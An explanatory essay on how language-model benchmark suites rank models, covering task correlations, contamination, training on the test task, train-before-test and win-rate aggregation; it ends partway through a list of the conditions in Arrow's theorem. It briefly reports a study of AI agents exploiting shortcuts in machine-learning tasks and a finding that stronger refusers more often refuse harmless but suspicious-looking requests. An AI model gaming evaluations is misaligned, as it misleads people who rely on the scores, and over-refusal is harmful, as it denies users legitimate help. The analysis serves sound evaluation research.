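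Small sets of questions give unstable rankings, so some disagreement was inevitable. To allow for this, Diddee and colleagues calculated

rank divergence = τ(small sample of the benchmark, full benchmark) − τ(questions found, small sample of the benchmark)

where τ is Kendall's tau between the two rankings and the samples match the number of questions found. A value near zero means that the questions found rank the models about as well as a sample of the benchmark would.

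The rankings diverged slightly for some uses and widely for others, and in a few the order was partly reversed. For instance, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism ranked almost last on related questions from HellaSwag.

Diddee and colleagues identify three causes by reading the questions:

- *The scoring rewards something different.* The Hinduism benchmark asks which god is associated with a flying elephant. One of the HellaSwag questions asks how an article about learning ancient Hinduism continues.
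- *The label covers different skills.* Under "solving puzzles", one source asks about the order of coloured objects on a desk, and another has a user asking for help with a first crossword.
- *One source tests a skill directly and the other puts it in a situation.* Under "writing programs", one asks for a function, while the other describes a job interview in which the candidate has just come up with an algorithm.

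With only eight models, a few swaps in the ranking can change tau considerably. The HellaSwag example is also a poor test of religious knowledge, since a person could choose a sensible continuation without knowing any Hindu gods. But anyone who assembled a suite by label would make the same mistake of treating it as one.

BBQ is labelled a social bias benchmark, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations, and the right answer is often "not answerable". A model can get such a question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two.

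### The case that task choice matters little

A serious objection is that good models tend to outperform poor ones on most tasks, so two sensible suites should usually rank models similarly. If so, the instability in the studies above comes mainly from comparing similar models or using very narrow sets of questions.

The best evidence for the reply is in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026). Smola collected the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and of 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. He then computed the *principal components* of each set, the weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture the most variation between models. Two components accounted for 90% of the variation on MMLU, and eight did so on the pooled leaderboards. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, he would have needed nearly as many components as benchmarks.

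A few benchmarks should therefore be enough to predict the rest. Smola tested this in four steps:

1. He set aside a tenth of the models and estimated the correlations between benchmarks from the others.
2. He used those correlations to pick a few benchmarks that would stand in well for the rest.
3. He took the set-aside models' scores on the chosen benchmarks and predicted their other scores by linear regression.
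4. He compared the predictions with the real scores.

The table shows the results for *facility location*, one of his two best selection methods. This method adds benchmarks one at a time so that every benchmark correlates as closely as possible with at least one of those chosen. R² is the share of the variation in the other scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

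| Collection of scores | Models | Benchmarks | R², one chosen | R², five chosen | R², five at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.860 | 0.919 | 0.890 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 0.317 | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| Papers and model cards | 83 | 49 | −0.033 | 0.053 | 0.120 |

On MMLU, scores on a single subject predict scores on the other 56 very well. Five random subjects predict the rest almost as well as five carefully chosen ones, as we would expect if the choice of subjects mattered little. The chosen five were professional psychology, a miscellaneous category and three kinds of mathematics. For 48 of the other subjects, the best stand-in was either professional psychology or the miscellaneous category.

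*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different prediction method. On two large public collections of scores, the method predicted scores more accurately than each benchmark's median did.

Desai and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. They ran 53 instruction-tuned models zero-shot on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the analysis. They then tested whether one underlying ability could explain a model's answers on two benchmarks or each benchmark needed its own. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, allowing two abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 0.016. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from one another.

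Part of the remaining disagreement may also come from differences in how well the models' earlier training prepared them for each benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Across 24 benchmarks and 61 models, this made the rankings from different benchmarks agree much more closely. However, the results concern what a model can achieve after such training, and Zhang and colleagues still recommend direct testing for models that people will use as they are.

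### Limits of the correlation

MMLU is the most favourable case for agreement between tasks, because its subjects all use four-option questions in the same layout, and a shared format makes rankings more alike. In Desai and colleagues' analysis of why some pairs of benchmarks rank models alike, the way a benchmark is scored was about twice as good a predictor as the ability it is meant to measure (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). On the pooled leaderboards, which mix many formats, five well-chosen benchmarks left 39% of the variation unexplained.

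The third collection comes from papers and model cards, where developers report different benchmarks for different models, so few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Smola could not estimate the correlations between benchmarks reliably, and none of his selection methods did significantly better than random choice. The benchmarks may still be related, but someone who picks tasks from such reports has little basis for assuming that the missing ones would give similar results.

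Some abilities also conflict. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious.

Even where correlations are high, they describe models that range from very weak to very strong. Most people choose between a few similar ones. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general ability g, which is the same on every task, and a specific part u, which is independent for each task. If all tasks have the same spread, the correlation between any two of them is

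ρ = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

If ρ is 0.9 across all models, the variance of g is nine times that of u. In a group of models whose general abilities are only a third as spread out, the variance of g is a ninth as large, which makes it equal to the variance of u. So ρ falls to 0.5, even though the tasks and the spread of the models' specific strengths are the same.

For normally distributed scores, the share of pairs of models that change order between two tasks is

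1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

Two tasks disagree about which of two models is better 14% of the time when the correlation between the tasks, ρ, is 0.9, and 33% of the time when it is 0.5. So someone choosing between close models can expect two tasks to disagree about a third of the time, even if those tasks agree well across the full range of models.

Averaging helps because the specific parts tend to cancel. The correlation between two separate suites of k tasks each is Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u)/k). For the close models, where two single tasks correlate at 0.5, two suites of eight tasks would correlate at 0.89. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but it assumes the specific parts are independent. If a model has an advantage on a whole type of task, adding more tasks of that type doesn't cancel it.

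Five MMLU subjects achieve an R² of roughly 0.92, which leaves a typical prediction error of about 28% of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 0.08). If the models' scores on a subject had a standard deviation of 15 points, the error would be about 4 points. On the pooled leaderboards, it would be about 9 points. With an error of either size, the predictions can tell a weak model from a strong one, but they can't settle most comparisons between neighbours on a leaderboard.

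*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) studies conversations in European languages. For five current models, its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), 0.40 with those on the science test GPQA Diamond, and 0.00 with those on BrowseComp, which tests web research. A tau of 0.00 means that half of the ten pairs of models were in the opposite order, if there were no ties. Five models are too few for firm conclusions.

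### A base model and its tuned version

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is harder still. Both have the same pretraining, so their general abilities should be close, and much of the difference between their scores comes from how tuning changed performance on particular types of task.

Across all 35 models in the LaMini data, the correlation between the mean score on the six classification tasks and the mean on the other nine tasks is 0.40. This is low because the base models' classification scores are a poor measure of their ability. Across the 17 pairs of a base model and its tuned version, the correlation between the gain on the six tasks and the gain on the other nine is 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few pairs.

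LLaMA and GPT-J are the clearest cases. Tuning raised their classification means by 21.9 and 20.8 points but lowered their means on the other nine tasks by 2.2 and 3.2 points. A researcher could not have predicted either loss from the classification gains. The assumption of independence also fails here, because tuning improved most of the classification tasks together. A suite with ten classification tasks instead of six would have made the tuned models look even better.

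In Smola's results, predictions were usually worse for model families that were absent from the data used to estimate the correlations. A new tuning method could also make predictions worse, because scores on different tasks may no longer be related as they were in earlier models.

### What a suite is a sample of

No complete list of language tasks exists, and researchers don't choose tasks at random. If they could draw fifteen at random from such a list, a model's average score would estimate how well it does on the whole list, and they could work out how much that average would vary with a different draw.

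Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) base a broader objection on this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, with separate rooms for things on a wall and for carrots. They argue that suites such as GLUE are put together in much the same way, from "samples of convenience", and then treated as tests of general language understanding.

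GLUE's developers informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They discarded many for practical reasons, such as restrictive licences, awkward formats or scores that were already too high. Raji and colleagues point out that the final set omits whole areas of language use, including pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It also mixes knowledge of language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is too open-ended for any finite set of questions to cover.

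The objection concerns *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. A larger suite doesn't solve the problem, because if nobody has said what the tasks are meant to represent, nobody can tell whether a sixteenth task makes the collection more or less representative.

A suite of conveniently chosen benchmarks can still be useful if it predicts results on other tasks, and Smola's correlations are evidence that it often does. But when he left a whole group of benchmarks out of the selection, such as one type of task for text-embedding models, the chosen benchmarks predicted the missing group no better than a random choice would have. His method finds benchmarks that predict results for the tasks on its list, but it has no particular advantage for other tasks. Using a suite to predict results on new tasks is therefore justified only when they resemble the old ones,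 which someone has to judge.

Raji and colleagues also quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff on what an average means. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling irises apart, but even 99% might be too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A one-point improvement therefore matters more on some datasets than on others, but a plain average counts every point equally.

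### What a stated purpose changes

Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks test concrete, well-defined tasks in a known context. A purpose of that kind gives an evaluator a reason to include a task and to give it a particular weight. If pⱼ is the share of the intended use that task j represents, the natural score is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

The plain average is the special case in which every task has the same share.

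BenchHub tried this with five imagined applications. For an English legal chatbot, it used legal questions that required reasoning and written answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first of the 15 models on these questions, while Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B ranked first on a general mixture of subjects. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the first two places stayed the same, but Mistral-Small rose to third and Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped out of the top five. The top five changed in all five applications. The tests only approximate these applications, since they were assembled from existing questions, and nobody checked the results against the performance of a real chatbot or guide.

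For the three models in the LaMini table, we can work out how precisely a user has to know what share of the intended work is classification. Call that share w, and assume that the six classification tasks represent this part of the work and the other nine tasks represent the rest. A model's score is then w times its mean on the six plus (1 − w) times its mean on the nine.

| Share of classification | Best model |
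| --- | --- |
| below 6.9% | LLaMA |
| 6.9% to 11.2% | Alpaca |
| above 11.2% | LaMini-LLaMA |

The plain average of all fifteen tasks corresponds to a classification share of 40%. The published order holds for any user who expects at least an eighth of their work to be classification, so they don't need an exact figure. The order reverses if they expect almost no classification.

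## When the tested tasks were also training tasks

The classification tasks that put LaMini-LLaMA ahead of LLaMA also appear in the main public collections of instruction data. A zero-shot score on them may therefore measure how well a model handles familiar kinds of questions, though readers may take it as evidence of skill on new ones.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

People who call a task unseen may mean any of these:

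- *The prompt contains no solved examples.* This is what "zero-shot" means, and anyone who has the prompt can check it.
- *The tuning data contains no tasks of that type.* For SST, the film-review task, this rules out every other sentiment dataset as well. Checking it requires a list of the tuning data.
- *The model never trained on the test questions.* For SST, these are 872 particular reviews. Checking it requires a search of all the training text, including the pretraining text. The usual name for a violation is *contamination*.

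Each can be true without the others. A model tuned on thousands of other film reviews may never have trained on those 872, and a base model with no instruction tuning may have trained on a web page that lists them with their answers.

### FLAN's held-out clusters

Some earlier researchers called a dataset unseen if it wasn't in the tuning data. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule for FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test natural language inference, they tuned a model without any inference datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, since deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other.

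This meant tuning a separate model for each tested cluster. "FLAN" is therefore several models, and its scores on inference and closed-book question answering come from different ones.

Under this rule, a gain is fairly good evidence that tuning helps with new types of task. Scores on the held-out clusters generally rose as Wei and colleagues added more clusters to the tuning data, although adding the sentiment cluster made almost no difference. But FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Many of these tasks involve finishing a sentence, which a base model already does without instructions.

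The FLAN models that got worse on held-out tasks had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks may have used up their capacity. All 17 LaMini models are in that size range, yet the average score rose for 14 of them. This is a reason to suspect the LaMini suite wasn't really held out, though the two projects used different models and data.

### How later collections gave up the rule

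The rule takes a lot of compute and never produces a single model trained on all the tasks. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the data used to train Flan-T5, a later Google family in which each model trains on one large mixture. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023), the mixture has 1,836 tasks: 80 from a group built around the original FLAN data, 193 from P3, 1,554 from Super-Natural Instructions, and 9 that require written reasoning.

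Longpre and colleagues still held out MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, from the training mixture. They also reported a separate average for eight "held-in" tasks, whose datasets were in the mixture. The same change can affect the two kinds of score very differently.

| Change to the tuning data | Held-in average, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove input inversion | 73.8 → 73.8 | 50.3 → 41.7 |
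| Remove the few-shot prompts | 73.8 → 72.5 | 50.3 → 47.3 |

*Input inversion* means giving the model an answer and training it to write the question. It improved MMLU by 8.6 points but showed no benefit in the held-in average. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues left the original FLAN data out of an equally weighted mixture. The held-in average fell from 64.9 to 55.3, while MMLU fell only from 47.3 to 45.7.

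As the number of tuning tasks grew, held-in performance peaked at around 200 tasks, whereas MMLU scores kept rising up to the full set for all but the smallest model.

### Flan-T5 in the LaMini comparison

Wu and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 on their fifteen tasks. The version with 783 million parameters averages 66.3, above both LLaMA-7B (58.3) and LaMini-LLaMA-7B (65.7), which are about nine times its size. But Flan-T5's training mixture covers all fifteen tasks.

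| Part of Flan-T5's mixture | LaMini tasks it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Original FLAN collection | ARC, HellaSwag, MRPC, both MultiNLI sets, OpenBookQA, PIQA, ReCoRD, RTE, SST, WiC, WinoGrande, WSC273 |
| P3 | RACE, SciQ |

WSC273 has 273 test questions and no training set, so Flan-T5 may have trained only on related datasets such as WinoGrande. The other fourteen rows normally have separate training and test questions. The score of 66.3 is therefore probably not due to contamination, but it is zero-shot only in the sense that the prompts had no examples.

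Splitting the suite as before shows where the small model's advantage lies. These means are calculated from the published scores.

| Tasks | Flan-T5 (783 million) | LLaMA (7 billion) | LaMini-LLaMA (7 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six classification tasks | 78.9 | 49.1 | 71.0 |
| Nine other tasks | 57.9 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| The same nine without SciQ | 53.4 | 64.2 | 61.2 |

Flan-T5 was trained on the other tasks too, and it still scores only 30.7 on ARC and 48.7 on HellaSwag. Training on a task seems to help most when a model mainly has to learn how to use a few labels, and much less when it needs knowledge that a small model lacks. The comparison is good evidence that a small model can become a strong classifier for tasks it was trained on, but not that Flan-T5 would beat LLaMA on a new kind of task.

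LaMini-LLaMA was also trained on some of the tested tasks, since more than half of its 2.58 million instructions came from P3 and FLAN. In its case, though, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the answers, so some of the labels were presumably wrong. FLAN contains MultiNLI, and the two MultiNLI rows account for nearly all of LaMini-LLaMA's lead over Alpaca. Alpaca's general instructions probably included few inference questions, so the lead may reflect only this difference in training.

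Wu and colleagues also tuned Flan-T5 further on the LaMini data. The extra tuning lowered its average from 66.3 to 60.8. More than half of the loss came from RTE, which fell from 87.4 to 65.0, and the two MultiNLI sets, which fell 11.0 points each.

### Which data raises the average

Wu and colleagues compared their data sources by tuning models on 52,000 examples from each. Some of the sources build on *self-instruct*, a method in which a language model writes new instructions based on a few sample tasks. Alpaca's data came from a version of this method. The table shows the fifteen-task average for two of the six models they tested.

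| Tuning data | Who wrote the answers | T5 (738 million) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| Alpaca | original | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Alpaca | gpt-3.5-turbo | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| New self-instruct instructions | gpt-3.5-turbo | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| The same with Wikipedia topics | gpt-3.5-turbo | 47.9 | 52.8 |
| P3 | original | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| P3 | gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.5 | 55.6 |
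| FLAN | original | 58.1 | 57.4 |
| FLAN | gpt-3.5-turbo | 56.3 | 56.7 |

Training T5 on the original Alpaca data lowered its average by 2.1 points, while training on P3 raised it by 4.4 and on FLAN by 5.2. We would expect this if the average mainly reflects training on the suite's own tasks. Training on the original P3 and FLAN answers also gave averages 0.7 to 1.8 points higher than training on gpt-3.5-turbo's answers, perhaps because the original answers follow the same conventions as the tests.

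Alpaca's instructions with new answers don't fit this account. T5 did almost as well when trained on them as when trained on P3 or FLAN, and GPT-2 reached its highest average with them. Wu and colleagues still group them with the sources that brought only marginal improvements. The new answers may have been better or more concise, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### What people preferred

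Wu and colleagues also had eight people grade the models' answers to 114 instructions of the kind that users might give an app. They took these from the 252 instructions published with Self-Instruct, using at most two per app and removing those that overlapped with tasks such as inference, sentiment analysis and summarisation. The raters gave grades from A to D without knowing which model wrote each answer, and the same person graded every model's answer to a given instruction.

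Here self-instruct-style data helped most, while P3 and FLAN mainly helped on the fifteen tasks. Flan-T5 did poorly despite its high average. Further tuning on suitable instructions improved the family's answers to general requests, although it lowered the largest Flan-T5's score on the suite by 5.5 points.

The disagreement arises partly because the user instructions deliberately left out several of the suite's task types, so practice on those tasks could help only indirectly. Also, in most of the suite the model only has to rank a few short options by probability, whereas a user who wants study notes needs several coherent paragraphs. The gpt-3.5-turbo answers averaged 21 tokens for P3 and 24 for FLAN, compared with 66 for the self-instruct instructions, so a model tuned on the P3 or FLAN answers has had little practice at writing long ones.

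The human ratings weren't neutral either. The 114 instructions came from the same project as the sample tasks behind the self-instruct data, so models tuned on that data may also have had an advantage. The raters could also be lenient about factual errors. One gave a B to a tuned Flan-T5's notes on American history, which mention "European colonization by Native Americans", while Alpaca, which wrote only a title, got a D.

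### Training on the test task

Base models can have the same kind of head start. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt use *training on the test task* to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). The practice need not involve the test questions, and they don't regard it as misconduct. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

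To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, the school mathematics test. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often use more computing power, so they fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

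Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, r is the chance level and ε is random error. The fit estimates c, the point at which a model starts to beat chance, and α, how fast accuracy rises with computing power beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training and tested them again. They trained the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K.

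| Test | Form of the question | Newer models' lead before | Lead after equal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | lettered options | 7.3 points | not significant |
| GSM8K | written answer | 19.1 points | not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | lettered options | 12.0 points | not significant |
| HellaSwag | lettered options | 11.4 points | not significant |
| MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag | cloze | not significant | not tested |

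The last row helps to show what the newer models had learned. If they had simply memorised the answers, they should also have done better with the cloze formulation. They led only when the options had letters, which points to practice with that format. (The prompts contained solved examples, so these aren't zero-shot scores.)

The extra training probably did not hide a real difference by making all the models look alike, because models with more pretraining still scored clearly higher afterwards, and the formula explained 99% of the variation on MMLU. As a further check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some of the older models on the task data. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without the training. Then training both groups on the task data removed the gaps.

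The experiment shows that task practice is enough to produce gaps of the observed size. It can't show what each newer model trained on, since most developers keep their data private. The newer models may still be an improvement. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion for a similar amount of pretraining computation, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. All of these models predate 2025, so the gap among current models may be quite different in size.

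### Fitting a leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard tested ARC and HellaSwag with the cloze formulation but MMLU with lettered options. Training on lettered multiple-choice questions would therefore have raised a model's MMLU score but had little effect on its ARC and HellaSwag scores. If one model led another by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and the two tied on the other four tests, its six-test average would be 4.4 points higher.

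The leaderboard listed base models separately from tuned ones to keep comparisons fair, but the base-model label didn't guarantee equal preparation. The models in the experiment all came from that category, and their technical reports mention no fine-tuning.

Some people went further and tuned models to match the leaderboard's separator tokens. This can raise scores because log-likelihood scoring depends on every character of the prompt. Training on one layout can make the right answer more probable after that layout without helping a user who types the question differently. Learning to answer multiple-choice questions in general is at least useful beyond one leaderboard.

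Developers can also fit the pretraining data to the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that does this openly. It measures how similar a sample of documents is to benchmark questions, then trains a simple classifier to recognise the most similar 10%. The classifier scores the whole collection, and by default the developer keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the text. Better scores on those benchmarks may reflect real learning, but the benchmarks are no longer independent tests because they helped select the training data.

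*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* finds that training on about half of a suite's tasks is often enough for a model to rank first by plain average.

### Checking for the test questions

Contamination is hard to rule out. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had no public figures for how much of the test data was in their training data. Outsiders can't measure this overlap without access to the training data.

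Even a developer with full access to the training data can miss some contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reviews several ways this can happen. A search for matching text misses paraphrased test questions and can miss training datasets derived from a benchmark. Information about the test can also leak through the scores alone, if a developer tests many versions of a model on the same questions and keeps the best.

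Some developers now check their training data for more than exact copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and two years of a mathematics competition. The check combines exact matching, near-duplicate detection and an assessment of meaning. This is a much better safeguard than text matching alone, but a clean result would rule out overlap only with those particular test items. Training data could pass the check and still contain thousands of other problems of the same type.

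### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prohibit training on the test task. They compare such training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to give every model the same task training before the test.

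Zhang and colleagues, whose rankings agreed better after equal training, used this method and call it *train-before-test*. Their 61 models include base and instruction-tuned ones of up to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks come from lm-eval, each has at least 1,000 training examples, and eleven of the fifteen LaMini rows are among them. The procedure for each model and benchmark was:

1. Test the model zero-shot as it is.
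2. Train it for five epochs on the benchmark's training questions, at three different learning rates.
3. Keep the version that does best on a separate validation set.
4. Test that version zero-shot on the test questions.

They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. If there were no ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of model pairs differently before the training and 12% after it.

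The improvement was largest where the LaMini suite also splits. One of the paper's categories, language understanding, includes SST, MRPC, RTE, WiC and MultiNLI.

| Rankings compared | Tau, models as they are | Tau, after equal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding and question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Language understanding and science | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Question answering and science | 0.66 | 0.81 |

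("Science" here means SciQ and PIQA.) Unequal training on the tested tasks therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the conflict between classification scores and the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra training itself creates the agreement. They measured *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on text from 2025, which is newer than any of the models. For base models, the perplexity ranking before any extra training already agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (tau 0.78), so the shared ranking appears to reflect the quality of pretraining. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (tau 0.51).

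### What equal training no longer measures

Train-before-test measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's *potential*. This is useful to a company that plans to train the model on its own data, but less useful to someone who will use the model as released.

The procedure also can't show whether a model follows instructions for a type of task it has never trained on, because it trains the model on the task first. FLAN's held-out clusters were meant to test that ability.

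Equal training can remove the effect of instruction tuning that a researcher wants to study. In the paper's example ranking on question answering, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version are 16 places apart as released but adjacent after the extra training. If Wu and colleagues had trained LLaMA and LaMini-LLaMA on every task before testing, much of the 7.4-point gap would probably have disappeared. That would have compared what the two models can learn more fairly, but it would have been a poor guide to which instruction dataset to use.

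The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version based on reinforcement learning that doesn't need this data, and reports that it brings the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, much closer together. Both versions require changing the model, which some companies that sell access to their models don't readily allow.

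## Ranking models by wins instead of average scores

A plain average gives a point on one task the same weight as a point on any other. One way to address this problem is to rescale the scores. A more radical way is to use only each task's ranking of the models, so that the metric and the spread of scores no longer matter.

A suite then works like an election in which the tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and each task's ranking of the models is a ballot. Researchers in *social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, have compared ways of counting such ballots since the 18th century, and many of their results apply to benchmarks.

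### Three ways to count the votes

Three rules come up most often in work on benchmarks. For k tasks and n models:

- *Mean win rate* is the share of its comparisons with other models that a model wins, over all tasks.
- *Borda count* gives a model n − 1 points for coming first on a task, n − 2 for coming second, and so on down to 0 for coming last. The model's total is the sum over all tasks.
- *Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time and puts A above B if A beats B on more tasks than B beats A.

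If wⱼ is the number of models that A beats on task j, with a tie counting as half a win, and rⱼ is A's rank on that task, then

mean win rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / (k × (n − 1))

Borda count = (n − r₁) + (n − r₂) + … + (n − rₖ)

A is above B by majority if (number of tasks where sⱼ(A) > sⱼ(B)) > (number of tasks where sⱼ(B) > sⱼ(A))

where sⱼ(A) is A's score on task j. A model in place r on a task beats n − r others, so the Borda count is just the total number of wins, and it always gives the same order as mean win rate. So does the mean rank, which some papers report instead, because mean win rate = (n − mean rank) / (n − 1).

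For the three models in the LaMini table, the results are:

| | LLaMA | Alpaca | LaMini-LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins out of 30 comparisons (Borda count) | 10 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Mean win rate | 33.3% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| Mean rank | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Task mean | 58.3 | 62.3 | 65.7 |

LaMini-LLaMA and Alpaca each beat LLaMA on ten tasks and lose on five. LaMini-LLaMA beats Alpaca on eight tasks, loses on six and ties on RTE. Pairwise majority therefore gives the same order as the other rules.

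Papers differ in how they treat ties. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give no credit for a tie and divide by n instead of n − 1. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* gives both tied models a full win and counts each model as tying with itself. LaMini-LLaMA's win rate would be 40.0% under the first formula and 75.6% under the second. The three models rank in the same order each time, but win rates from different sources are not comparable.

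### What a count of wins ignores

LaMini-LLaMA beats LLaMA by 40.6 points on SST and by 0.4 points, or two questions, on OpenBookQA. Each result is one win.

Because win counts ignore margins, they reduce the influence of the two MultiNLI sets, which supply nearly all of LaMini-LLaMA's lead over Alpaca in points but only two of its 8.5 wins. Those two wins still decide the result. On the other thirteen tasks, each model wins six and they tie on one, so without MultiNLI their mean win rates would be equal.

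The drawback of ranking by wins is that trivial differences can decide the order. If Alpaca had answered one more question correctly on RTE and ten more on SciQ, its mean win rate would be 60.0% and LaMini-LLaMA's would be 56.7%. The same eleven answers would raise Alpaca's task mean by less than 0.1 points and leave it 3.3 points behind.

Tasks on which many models give a constant answer make this worse. If one of the 16 models that tie at 50.0 on WiC had answered one more question correctly, it would have passed the other 15. Its mean win rate over the fifteen tasks would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, and its task mean by 0.01 points.

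### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

A more serious defect of mean win rate is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison. This invented example lists the best model on each task first.

| Task | Two models | Four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

With only two models, A beats B on two of three tasks, so A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. Adding models C and D gives each model nine comparisons. A wins six of its nine (67%) and B wins seven (78%), so B now leads, even though A's and B's scores haven't changed.

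The reversal happens because C and D fall between B and A on task 3 but below both on the other two tasks. B is now three places ahead of A on task 3, while A is still only one place ahead of B on each of the others. In effect, mean win rate measures the margin between two models by how many other models rank between them instead of by points, so the margin depends on which models are included.

The same thing happens with real scores. On the nine LaMini tasks that don't involve classification, LLaMA beats Alpaca by five tasks to four, so it has the higher win rate when only those two models are compared. When LaMini-LLaMA is added, the two tie at 55.6%, because Alpaca beats LaMini-LLaMA on six tasks and LLaMA beats it on only five. LLaMA still ranks first by pairwise majority and by task mean.

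In the invented example, B's developer could exploit this by releasing C and D, two weaker versions of B that happen to be good at task 3. Related models are common on public leaderboards. The Open LLM Leaderboard data in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cover 4,507 models from 718 accounts, though people presumably uploaded most of the variants for other reasons.

Pairwise majority avoids the problem, since it compares A and B without looking at any other model. But it may fail to produce a ranking at all. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called X, Y and Z:

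| Number of tasks | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y by six tasks to three, Y beats Z by seven to two, and Z beats X by five to four. Every model loses to some other model, so none can be first. Mean win rate does give a result here, a tie between X and Y with ten wins each. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model without changing how any task orders the first three, and Y moves ahead of X by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for X, but the listed orders give 16.)

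### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some fault of this kind. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. Suppose that a rule uses only the rankings from each task and must turn any possible set of them into one overall ranking. With at least three models, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- *No dictator.* No single task settles the overall order whatever the other tasks show.
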